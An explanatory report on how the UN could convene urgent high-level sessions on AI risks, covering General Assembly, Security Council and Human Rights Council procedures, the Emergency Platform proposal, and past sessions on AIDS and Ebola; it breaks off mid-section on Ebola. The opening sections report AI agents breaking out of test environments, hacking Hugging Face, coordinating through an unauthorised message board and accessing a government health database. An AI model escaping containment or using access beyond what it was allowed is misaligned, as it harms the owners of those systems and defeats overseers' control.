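# How the UN could convene urgent high-level sessions on AI risks

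## What is an urgent high-level UN session, and why is one sought for AI?

In the second half of 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, for instance by writing and running its own code. In July, a swarm of agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Joris de Mooij describes both incidents in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the September meetings at the United Nations (UN) in New York.

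Calls for international coordination followed quickly. De Mooij reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate, the yearly round of addresses by world leaders, mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" launched by Finland and Norway, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Some of the companies joined in. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 11 AI leaders and 18 heads of state and government had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But while people linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown in development, the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, The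 Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports.

The UN is an obvious place for such coordination because nearly every state belongs to it and it can bring them together at short notice. "Urgent high-level session" is an informal name for several kinds of meeting, not a term of UN law. These meetings differ in who calls them, who attends and what they can decide.

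### The Assembly, the Council and the Secretary-General

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most other questions need a simple majority. In practice, the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*.

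The Assembly may discuss almost anything, but Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives it only the power to make recommendations. Governments have no legal duty to carry out its resolutions, even those they voted for. The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs. For example, the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who then owe their share.

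The Security Council is smaller and more powerful. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. It can impose sanctions and, in some circumstances, authorise military force. However, each permanent member can veto any non-procedural decision. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold a veto, so the Council could bind states on AI only if neither used it.

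The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in either body. António Guterres, who leaves the post at the end of December 2026, has made AI one of his main causes. In September he called global coordination on its risks "indispensable", Arab News reported. The Charter gives the Secretary-General one formal means of influence, the right to bring to the Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace. Otherwise he has to rely on persuasion, which he can attempt by making proposals, publishing documents, inviting governments to talks and hosting meetings.

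### Four kinds of meeting

The General Assembly's regular session opens each September and lasts, with breaks, until shortly before the next one. A special session is separate from the regular session and covers one subject. Either the Security Council or a majority of UN members can request one. The Assembly had held 32 special sessions by August 2026.

An emergency special session is rarer and faster. It can open within 24 hours of a valid request when the Council is deadlocked over a threat to peace, which in practice means that a permanent member has used its veto. The Assembly has held 11 since it created the procedure in 1950. An emergency session gives the Assembly no extra legal force, and even a resolution that wins two-thirds of the votes is non-binding, according to the United Nations' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session*. But it lets states debate and vote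 on the matter despite the veto.

A "high-level" meeting is one for heads of state, heads of government or ministers. It usually takes place within a regular session, so it needs no special procedure. The Assembly agreed on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, its targets on poverty, health and the environment, at such a meeting in September 2015. A special session that presidents attend is also high-level in this sense.

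Unlike all of these, a summit that the Secretary-General co-hosts is not a meeting of the Assembly. One example is the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. The hosts chose whom to invite. Global Issues reported that those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI industry leaders, the heads of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test AI models) and a senior diplomat representing the United States. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

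A co-hosted summit suits urgent issues because it needs no majority and cannot be vetoed. It can also include company executives alongside foreign ministers. However, its conclusions represent only the hosts and those who later endorse them. After the Bridgetown meeting, it was still unclear which states would formally join the closing appeal, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

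### What a meeting can produce

The easiest thing for an urgent session to produce is attention, and its value is easy to underrate. Once a session is scheduled, a ministry has to write a position, so someone there has to learn the subject. Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

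A meeting can also issue a declaration, a text that sets out what the participants believe or intend. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown summit issued a "Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. At the summit, Guterres asked states for a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries could build their own safety systems on the framework, which would not be a treaty or regulation.

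A mandate, by which the Assembly creates a body or instructs someone to do a job, is more durable than a declaration because a panel or register keeps working after the session ends. Article 22 of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. It can act very fast. During the first emergency special session, over the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly gave the Secretary-General 48 hours to submit a plan for an international force to supervise the end of hostilities. The emergency session on Ukraine, which opened in 2022, called for an international register of the damage from the war, as United Nations University's *Reference table* notes. The Assembly has already used this power once for AI, when it established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

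Finally, governments and foundations can pledge money, though the hosts of a meeting can name a target before any donor has committed. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown closing text named no donors and contained no firm commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung.

None of these products is a rule that a company must obey. The Assembly addresses its recommendations to member states or to the Security Council, and the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through the Council's enforcement measures. Even those measures work through governments. The Security Council's sanctions lists can name individuals and organisations, according to *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, a guide from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations,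 but national authorities freeze the accounts and stop the shipments. The Security Council could in principle list an AI developer, but the possibility is remote because most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which holds a veto.

A UN meeting can therefore change what an AI company does if a government legislates afterwards or the company agrees to change voluntarily. Mottley described legislation at Bridgetown as the only real check on concentrated power. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch", a condition of sale that would let Barbados cut off a foreign model in an emergency. Companies can make voluntary commitments without the UN. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that accepted ten principles for responsible development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British-based charity that runs conferences,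 according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual examples are the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term has no fixed technical definition, so a model that counts as frontier AI this year may no longer qualify in two years. Drafters of any international text that uses the term have to account for this.

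A capability risk arises from what an AI system can do, whether or not it has yet caused harm. If a model can guide a person with no scientific training through producing a dangerous pathogen, the risk exists even if nobody has yet asked it to do so. France used this kind of reasoning when it brought frontier AI before the Security Council in September 2026, arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

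A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, that is meant to trigger a safeguard or a meeting. For example, a developer might decide to restrict a model to vetted customers once it can break into a well-defended corporate network in a test without human help. States could use the same test and agree to meet within a set number of days after a model passes it. Setting the level beforehand means nobody has to argue about where it should be while under pressure to ignore it.

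Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The July incident is a partial example, since the agents left the environment meant to contain them and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) described incidents of the technology "falling out of the control of humans" as one reason AI became a major topic at the Assembly. Many researchers worry about a graver case, in which operators try to shut a system down and fail.

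Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A single system that could do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a software engineer as well as a good professional in each field would meet many versions of the definition. People disagree about where to set the bar and whether any existing system clears it, which makes AGI an awkward basis for a formal procedure. A system can also be dangerous without being AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed skill at hacking and some ability to work together, but they didn't need expertise in unrelated fields such as accountancy.

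### Meeting after harm and meeting on a warning

The General Assembly met over Suez in 1956, when foreign forces were already on Egyptian territory, and over Ukraine in 2022, days after Russia began its full-scale invasion. Delegates in both sessions argued about blame and the remedy, but they did not have to prove that the invasions had happened.

The Charter does not require states to wait for that point. It covers threats to the peace as well as breaches of it, and the Secretary-General may alert the Council to a matter that only "may threaten" peace. But meeting on a warning is difficult because delegates have to judge whether the danger is real and how near it is, and much of the evidence about AI is held by the companies that build the systems. The incentives are also poor, because if the meeting works and the harm never comes, critics can say the alarm was false, and the governments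 that paid for precautions will have little to show for them. Still, some harms are too large, or too hard to reverse, for a meeting afterwards to be of much use.

AI in late 2026 falls somewhere between the two situations. Agents had already broken into real systems, so there was something to investigate, but the damage was small compared with what the warnings describe. At Bridgetown, Guterres cited recent cyberattacks and outages, as well as the alarm that some developers were themselves raising, which he said governments had "a responsibility" to take seriously. President Donald Trump had dismissed such warnings as a "hoax", according to Arab News. Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret the same few events. A government that regards the July break-in as an ordinary cyberattack with an unusual culprit would see it as a matter for security engineers and perhaps the police,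 while one that regards it as an early and fairly mild case of loss of control has a reason to meet with other states before the next one.

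## Who can call an urgent UN session, on what grounds and how quickly?

An urgent UN meeting starts when a government asks for one, a group of governments votes for one, or the Secretary-General writes a letter. These are political decisions, and no laboratory result or casualty figure automatically triggers a meeting. The routes differ mainly in how many states have to agree and how long they have to do it. In the table below, 97 UN members means a majority of all 193, including any that don't vote.

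| Route | Who can start it | Votes needed | Legal ground | Time limit | Number to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special session of the General Assembly | The Security Council, the Assembly itself or any UN member | A Council decision, 97 UN members, or an Assembly resolution | Article 20 of the Charter; any subject | 15 days from a valid request, after up to 30 days for others to concur if one member asked; none if the Assembly picks the date | 32 |
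| Emergency special session | The Security Council or any UN member | Any nine Council members, or 97 UN members | Resolution 377 A (V): a Council deadlock and an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression | 24 hours from a valid request | 11 |
| High-level meeting | Any UN member, with a draft resolution | A majority of those voting, though usually consensus | The Assembly's control of its own agenda | None | No numbered series |
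| Security Council meeting | The Council's president, any Council member, any UN member or the Secretary-General | None, or nine if a member contests the agenda | Articles 35 and 99 of the Charter; the Council's own rules | None; often hours or days | 8,980 by 27 February 2022 |
| Human Rights Council special session | Any member of that council | 16 of its 47 members | Assembly resolution 60/251; a human rights subject | Normally two to five working days | The 40th was due on 7 December 2026 |

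### Special sessions

Article 20 of the Charter provides for special sessions "as occasion may require", so states that wanted one on AI would not have to show that AI threatens peace.

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* set the timetable. Rule 8 gives the Secretary-General 15 days from the request to open the session. Rule 10 requires at least 14 days' notice if the Security Council requested the session, and at least 10 if the members did. A special session requested by the Council can therefore open only on the 14th or 15th day, however urgent the matter.

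One state can also start the process alone by writing to the Secretary-General under rule 9. The Secretary-General must immediately inform the other members and ask whether they agree. If a majority agrees within 30 days, the Assembly must meet within the next 15, so a successful request can take about 45 days. Britain used this procedure to call the first special session, on Palestine. It made its request on 2 April 1947, and the Assembly met on 28 April. By 15 May, the Assembly had voted to set up a Special Committee on Palestine.

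Such requests have been unusual. Rule 7 lets the Assembly set the date of a special session itself by ordinary resolution. The United Nations lists 32 special sessions, the latest in 2021. The Assembly convened at least 25 of them by its own resolution or decision, including those on AIDS in 2001 and COVID-19 in 2020. The Security Council called only one by resolution, a second session on Palestine in 1948.

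Rule 7 sets no deadline, and most of the special sessions held under it were not urgent. The 2021 session on corruption met from 2 to 4 June. Parties to the UN's anti-corruption convention had discussed its organisation and political declaration at a conference in Abu Dhabi in December 2019, almost 18 months earlier, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's page *Special session of the General Assembly against corruption*. Preparations probably take this long partly because governments seek consensus, and it takes a long time to write a text that none of them will oppose. Every special-session resolution on the UN's list since 1989 passed without a vote.

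The procedure can move faster when states want it to, though it is still slow for a war. In July 1961 French and Tunisian forces fought over the naval base at Bizerte, in Tunisia. The Assembly met in special session the next month and passed a resolution on 25 August, 37 days after the crisis began, by 66 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

### Emergency special sessions

The faster procedure dates from the Korean War. The Soviet Union had boycotted the Security Council in the first half of 1950, which allowed the other members to authorise the defence of South Korea. When the Soviet delegate returned in August, he could veto any further action. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted resolution 377 A (V), known as "Uniting for Peace", so that it could act when a veto blocked the Council.

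The resolution has two conditions, quoted in full in the United Nations' *Emergency Special Sessions*. The Council must have failed in its responsibility for peace "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members", and there must appear to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures. It can recommend armed force only for a breach or an act of aggression, according to the operative text in Wikipedia's *Emergency special session of the United Nations General Assembly*. A danger that has not yet materialised would be at most a threat, so it could justify a session but not a recommendation to use force.

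Any nine of the Security Council's 15 members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session. The Secretary-General must give at least 12 hours' notice.

The 24-hour limit starts only when a request is valid, and a request from one state becomes valid only once a majority of members has agreed to it. The Secretary-General must consult members by the fastest means available, but they have up to 30 days to reply. After two American vetoes over Israeli settlement building in East Jerusalem, Qatar requested an emergency session on behalf of the Arab states on 31 March 1997. The session opened on 24 April, more than three weeks later, though this was still quicker than the slowest special session could be.

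The procedure is also harder to use for a new subject such as AI, because it depends on a deadlock in the Security Council. A government that wanted an emergency session on AI would first have to lose a vote on the subject there.

The 1950 resolution provides for an emergency session of the Assembly only "if not in session at the time". Today the Assembly is nearly always in session. The session that opened in September 2025 had reached its 106th plenary meeting by 24 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Plenary, 106th Meeting (PM) 24 July 2026* (2026). When the Council referred the war between India and Pakistan to the Assembly under Uniting for Peace in 1971, delegates took it up in the regular session already under way, United Nations University notes. Practice has since become less strict, and in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory,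 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, identified no rule against holding regular and emergency sessions at the same time.

### From veto to opening: Ukraine in February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on Thursday 24 February 2022. The next day, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution from the United States and Albania that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Eleven members voted for the draft, more than the nine it needed, but it failed because Russia vetoed it.

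On the Sunday, the Council met again and voted on whether to call an emergency special session. The votes were the same, with eleven in favour, Russia against and the same three abstentions, but this time the motion passed, as resolution 2623.

Article 27 of the Charter exempts procedural matters from the veto, so any nine votes are enough to pass them. The Friday draft condemned a war and made demands, so the veto applied. The Sunday resolution was procedural because it only decided that another UN body should discuss the war. If a permanent member could veto such a referral, Uniting for Peace would be useless, since the procedure exists for cases in which a permanent member is already blocking the Council.

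The Secretary-General notified all member states that same Sunday, and the session opened at 10 a.m. on Monday 28 February, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session*. It opened less than three days after the veto, and most of that time passed before the Council requested the session.

The agenda item for the 2022 session was a letter that Ukraine had sent to the Council's president on 28 February 2014, as Russia was seizing Crimea. Ukraine had no seat on the Council then, but it used Article 35, which lets any UN member bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the attention of the Council or the Assembly. The legal groundwork was therefore already in place in 2022, and after months of Russian troop movements most governments knew their position. A session on an unfamiliar subject would probably be harder to convene.

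The Assembly held six meetings in three days. On 2 March it adopted a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. It then adjourned the session without closing it and authorised its president to resume meetings whenever member states asked. By 24 February 2026 the session had resumed eight times, according to the list of sittings in the United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session*. The latest resumption required a letter from only two states, Ukraine and Latvia, which they sent on 18 February, according to UNN's *UN General Assembly resumes emergency session on Russian aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The Assembly met six days later. The tenth emergency session, on the occupied Palestinian territory, also remains open. Opening a session on a new subject is therefore harder than resuming one, because once a session exists, a letter from a few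 governments can bring back all 193 member states.

Russia's veto also led the Assembly to adopt resolution 76/262 in April 2022. It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the situation. The debate can go ahead without a state requesting it or a majority approving it. This is the closest the Assembly has come to an automatic trigger, but a veto is easy to define, and everyone can see that it has happened, which would not be true of most warnings about AI.

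### High-level meetings within a regular session

To call a high-level meeting, states draft a resolution that sets the subject, date and format, and the General Assembly adopts it. There is no legal test, minimum notice or deadline. Sponsors usually choose a date many months away, often in September, when heads of government come to New York anyway.

During a session, rule 15 allows the Assembly to add an item "of an important and urgent character" by a majority of those voting. Delegates normally cannot consider the item until seven days have passed and a committee has reported on it, but a two-thirds majority can waive both conditions. In principle, the Assembly could therefore take up a serious AI incident within days under its ordinary rules, provided that sponsors had a text ready and members were willing to move quickly.

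A meeting can also take place on schedule without producing its planned result. On 25 September 2026 the Assembly held a day-long meeting on preparing for pandemics, while an Ebola outbreak was growing quickly in Congo. Armenia and Rwanda had led negotiations on a declaration to close the meeting. The members could not agree on the text, and the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, postponed it, according to the Associated Press' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*. The European Union thought the text too weak on accountability for financing. The United States objected, among other things, to its mention of a future arrangement under which countries would share virus samples and receive tests, medicines and vaccines in return. The sponsors could have tried to win a vote instead of waiting for consensus, but a declaration about cooperation is worth less if the largest economies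 vote against it.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the quickest UN body to assemble. The Charter requires each member to keep a representative at headquarters at all times so that the Council can work continuously. Under its provisional rules of procedure, the president can call a meeting whenever he or she thinks one is necessary. The presidency passes to a different member each month. The president must call a meeting if any Council member asks, if a state brings in a dispute or situation under Article 35, or if the Secretary-General brings in a matter under Article 99.

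A request for a Security Council meeting needs no vote. If a member contests the agenda, nine votes are enough to adopt it, and no veto applies. In January 2022 the United States asked for a meeting about the Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. Russia objected that there was nothing to discuss and forced a vote on 31 January. Ten members supported the meeting, Russia and China opposed it, and three abstained, so it went ahead. The Council thus met on a warning more than three weeks before the invasion, though the meeting did not prevent the war.

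Article 99 has a wider scope than Article 35. Under Article 35, a state has to point to a dispute or to a situation that might lead to international friction, whereas under Article 99 the Secretary-General needs only to see a possible threat to peace, even if no states are in dispute. An AI system that could help its users attack power grids would fit Article 99 more easily, at least until one government accused another of wrongdoing.

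Secretaries-General have seldom invoked Article 99 openly, partly because doing so can show how little effect it has. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Security Council met two days later, but the United States vetoed a draft ceasefire resolution that had 13 votes in favour. On 12 December the General Assembly resumed its tenth emergency special session and demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. Guterres and the states that agreed with him had got both bodies to meet within six days, but they did not obtain a ceasefire.

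### The Human Rights Council

The Human Rights Council in Geneva has the lowest threshold of any UN body that calls special sessions by vote. The Assembly created it in 2006 and elects its 47 members. One member can request a special session, and one third of the membership, or 16 states, must support the request. Under the council's rules, the session should normally open two to five working days later.

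A recent case followed this timetable closely. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Pakistan requested a special session on Thursday 3 December on behalf of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, and the Human Rights Council scheduled it for the following Monday. Anadolu Agency's *UN Human Rights Council to hold special session on Rohingya* reports that 25 members had backed the request by then. It was to be the council's 40th special session in 20 years, more than the General Assembly has held since 1947.

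Most of these sessions have concerned a single country, but the council has also met on worldwide problems, including the food crisis in 2008 and the financial crisis in 2009. Sixteen states could therefore call a session on AI if they framed it as a human rights issue. That framing would suit mass surveillance better than the theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. Like the Assembly, the council can set up an investigation but cannot compel anyone.

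### The Emergency Platform

Nearly all of these routes were available when COVID-19 spread in 2020, but Guterres thought the international response had been too slow and fragmented, with each agency looking after its own sector. In 2021 he asked member states for the power to convene governments and other organisations himself, without waiting for a vote, when a large enough shock hit the world.

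He called this the Emergency Platform and described it in detail in a March 2023 UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*. The platform would have been a set of protocols for the UN to activate when needed, rather than an institution.

Its subject was the "complex global shock". Guterres defined this as an event with severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of the world's population, and with secondary effects across several sectors. He gave COVID-19 and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022 as examples. A local disaster would not qualify, and neither would an emergency that one specialised agency could handle. He listed seven kinds of future shock:

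- large climatic or environmental disasters
- pandemics with cascading effects
- high-impact events involving a biological agent, whether deliberate or accidental
- disruptions to global flows of goods, people or finance
- large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, or the loss of global digital connectivity
- a major event in outer space that disables critical systems on Earth
- unforeseen "black swan" events

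The list does not mention AI. A wave of cyberattacks by AI agents could have come under the fifth heading if it had disrupted enough of the world, and a pathogen designed with AI's help could have come under the third.

The Secretary-General would have decided when to activate the platform. He would first have consulted the president of the General Assembly, the president of the Security Council "as appropriate", the relevant national authorities or regional organisations, and the international agencies and lenders with a role in the crisis. He would have considered the severity and reach of the shock, how many sectors it affected, and whether an existing mechanism could cope. The brief suggests measures for some of these criteria, such as the number of people affected, but sets no numerical thresholds.

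Guterres described the activation as automatic, which is a little misleading because the proposal still relied on his judgement to start the platform. It was automatic only in that states would have given their permission in advance and would not have voted again when the shock came.

He would also have chosen the participants from outside government. Ministers and heads of state would have sat with UN agencies, international lenders such as the World Bank, regional bodies, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Guterres wanted every participant to make a specific commitment, such as money, technical help or a change of policy, and to accept responsibility for carrying it out. Agencies would have lent staff from a roster drawn up beforehand. Each activation would have lasted a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend, and he would have reported regularly to the General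 Assembly.

### Sovereignty, duplication and the replies

Member states mostly liked the general idea but disagreed about the details. Hoffman (2024) collected the objections, some of which contradict each other, in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

Several countries of the Global South, worried about sovereignty, insisted that the platform must follow the Charter's ban on intervening in a state's internal affairs and respect the interests of the states where the affected people live. Guterres had tried to meet this concern in advance by saying that the decision to convene would "fully respect" the sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence of states, and that each state would keep the primary responsibility for helping people on its own territory. But he promised only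 to consult the national authorities, so a government that objected could not have stopped him. It is debatable whether convening the platform would have amounted to interference, since it could not have sent anyone across a border but could have put a government under heavy pressure, with the UN's leadership, the lenders and the press all discussing its crisis at once.

Other critics said that the platform would duplicate the work of UN agencies and add a layer of administration. Guterres replied that it would be limited to high-level convening and advocacy, leave operations to the agencies, and support the Assembly and the Security Council without taking over their roles. This reply is convincing for shocks that cut across several mandates, as in 2022, when nobody at the UN was in charge of food, energy and finance together. It is less convincing for a shock with an obvious lead agency,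 but the proposal allowed for that by requiring the Secretary-General to consider whether an existing mechanism was adequate. A large AI incident would probably be the first kind of shock, since no UN agency is responsible for leading the response to one.

A more awkward objection was that the Secretary-General already had this power. In April 2022 Guterres had set up a Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance on his own initiative. He recruited six heads of state and government to champion it, and the Assembly welcomed the group in a resolution the next month. Critics asked why he needed a platform if he could do that without new authority. Some thought a formal procedure would weaken him by adding steps to something he could do freely.

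The episode shows that a Secretary-General can convene people without permission, but the platform would have added things he could not create alone. The Assembly would have asked every participating multilateral body, including the international lenders, to cooperate with him and report to him on its share of the response, though each would have remained accountable to its own governing body. Before the crisis, staff agreements would have been ready and governments would have known what to expect. Knowing what to expect matters because an improvised group depends heavily on who is Secretary-General and how well that person gets on with the main powers.

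Hoffman also describes a dispute about the trigger. Some wanted fixed numerical thresholds, so that politics could not decide which crises counted. Guterres preferred a qualitative judgement because he thought numerical criteria could mislead. Others suspected that a crisis would qualify as "global" only when it hurt rich countries. They pointed to debt and inflation, which had done disproportionate damage in poorer countries without prompting a comparable response. A numerical threshold would have reduced the Secretary-General's discretion but not the risk of favouring rich countries, because someone would still have had to decide whether to count deaths, lost income or the number of countries affected.

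A further criticism is that even the full version of the Emergency Platform would have done little about a dangerous AI capability, because it would have responded only after a risk had become a disaster. Under Guterres's definition, a complex global shock had to have happened already. If a laboratory had reported in confidence that its newest model could design a pandemic virus, the Secretary-General would have had no shock to respond to, because nobody would have fallen ill and no trade would have stopped.

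### What remained in Action 54

States negotiated the proposal in 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. Hoffman traces the text through four drafts, which became weaker over the year.

The Zero Draft of 26 January encouraged the Secretary-General to develop protocols and to "convene and operationalize an Emergency Platform" when a shock occurred. In May the negotiators changed this to the plural, lower-case "emergency platforms" to make clear that each crisis would have its own temporary arrangement, but still asked him to convene them. In July they removed the direct request to convene, kept the request to develop protocols in consultation with member states, and added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles. By 27 August he was only to "present" protocols for member states to consider, and to "promote the coordination"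 of the multilateral system, which earlier drafts had asked him to coordinate himself. A new sentence stated that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock.

That September, Hoffman still expected governments to agree to some type of coordination mechanism, but they agreed to less in Action 54 of the pact they adopted on 22 September 2024. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces the operative paragraph, which asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN system's response to complex global shocks. He must do this "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States", without duplicating the work of the UN's principal organs or of the agencies with emergency mandates. The paragraph does not create a platform, set protocols or define a trigger. The words "within existing authorities" also rule out the new authority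 that Guterres had asked for.

The follow-up has been modest. The Secretary-General's office set up an internal task team, which had a deadline of 30 April 2025. It then prepared a short paper, due by the end of that June, that mapped the existing mechanisms, proposed definitions and set out how to approach member states. The office planned to consult governments in the last three months of 2025, but in January 2026 the UN's page on the action still listed those consultations as the next step. These steps may be a sensible way to prepare a proposal, but they do not give anyone the power to call a meeting.

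A Secretary-General who wants to bring states together over an AI emergency therefore has roughly the powers Guterres had in April 2022. He can write to the Security Council or host a summit like the one at Bridgetown, but the governments and companies whose presence matters most can decline to attend such a summit.

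## How did the UN convene on AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19?

The UN took very different lengths of time to convene on three major health crises. In 2014 the Security Council and the General Assembly both acted on Ebola within six weeks of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declaring an emergency. The General Assembly held its special session on COVID-19 ten months after the WHO declared that emergency, and its special session on AIDS in June 2001, 20 years after doctors first described the disease.

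### AIDS: a special session with dated targets

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in June 1981, and the General Assembly first debated the disease in 1987. By the end of 2000, about 36 million people were living with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments had had ample warning by then, and UNAIDS, the UN programme on the disease, had been at work since 1996.

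The push for a special session came after some governments started to treat AIDS as a security problem, arguing that a disease killing soldiers, teachers and civil servants in large numbers could destabilise states. On 10 January 2000 the Security Council debated the effect of AIDS on peace and security in Africa, its first meeting on a health issue. The United States held the presidency that month, and Vice-President Al Gore chaired the meeting. The Council adopted nothing that day, but in July it passed resolution 1308, which dealt mainly with HIV among peacekeepers.

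A wider response required action by the General Assembly. Ukraine, which had a fast-growing epidemic, promoted the idea of a special session, and the Assembly put AIDS on its agenda in 2000. On 5 September, members adopted resolution 54/283, *Review of the problem of HIV/AIDS in all its aspects* (2000), without a vote. It called for a three-day session "as soon as possible" but did not set the dates.

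On 3 November 2000, a second resolution, 55/13, convened the session "as a matter of urgency" for 25 to 27 June 2001, almost eight months later. The draft began with ten sponsors, including Ukraine, Cuba, Ireland and Austria, according to a press release from the United Nations (2000). It had 97 by the time the Assembly adopted it, again without a vote. Money was a small obstacle at most. The Assembly's budget committee estimated that the first resolution could add $1,628,900 to the UN's two-year budget, according to United Nations records.

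No government opposed the session, yet it opened 293 days after the first resolution. Preparation took most of that time. In December 2000, a note from the Assembly's president set out a timetable of negotiations that ran until June. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution on Title and Arrangements* reports that in February the members settled the schedule, the topics of the round tables and the rules for admitting civil society groups. Meanwhile, diplomats had to write a declaration that nearly 190 governments would accept.

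The hardest disputes were about which groups the declaration should name. Western and Latin American governments wanted it to identify those at highest risk, including men who have sex with men, sex workers and people who inject drugs. Several Islamic states and the Holy See objected. The negotiators settled on a passage that mentions sexual practices and drug use as risk factors but does not name the groups. Delegates also spent part of the session's opening day arguing over whether a gay and lesbian rights organisation could take part in a round table, which the Assembly ultimately allowed.

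The compromise allowed a government to endorse the declaration and still run a national programme that ignored the people most likely to catch the virus. But a text that named them would probably have failed to win consensus, and epidemics were only beginning in some of the countries whose governments objected.

On 27 June the Assembly adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS* (2001) without a vote. Unlike most UN declarations, it attached dates and numbers to many of its promises:

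- By 2003, governments would have national AIDS strategies and budgets in place.
- By 2005, they would cut the share of people aged 15 to 24 living with HIV by 25 per cent in the most affected countries, and by 2010 they would do the same worldwide.
- By 2005, at least 90 per cent of people in that age group would have access to the information and services they needed to avoid infection.
- By 2005, governments would reduce the proportion of infants infected with HIV by 20 per cent, and by 2010 they would reduce it by half.
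- By 2005, annual spending on the epidemic in poorer countries would reach $7 billion to $10 billion.

There was no target for the number of people on antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus and had already cut deaths sharply in rich countries. The drugs were still too expensive for most African health services, though their price was falling quickly.

The declaration was non-binding, so its influence depended on follow-up. Governments agreed to report on their progress, and the Assembly kept AIDS on its agenda in later years. Campaigners could therefore hold ministers to targets and deadlines their own governments had accepted. The declaration also backed a new global fund for AIDS and health, which opened in January 2002 as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

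Many of the targets proved too ambitious. In 2006, UNAIDS found that fewer than half of young people correctly understood how to avoid HIV, far below the declaration's target. Treatment programmes expanded over the same years, thanks in large part to cheaper generic drugs, activists and a large American aid programme that began in 2003. The special session helped to organise that effort, but it is hard to say how much would have happened without it.

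### Ebola: two resolutions in two days

Ebola had caused small outbreaks in central Africa since 1976. The epidemic in West Africa was much larger, and the institutions responsible for responding were slow to recognise this. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In June Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity with treatment centres in the region, warned that it was out of control. On 9 July the Security Council issued a press statement, a non-binding text that records its members' concern.

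WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August 2014. The declaration did not oblige the Security Council to meet, and the international response remained far too small for several weeks. Airlines cancelled flights to the region and some states closed their borders, which made it harder for medical teams to get in.

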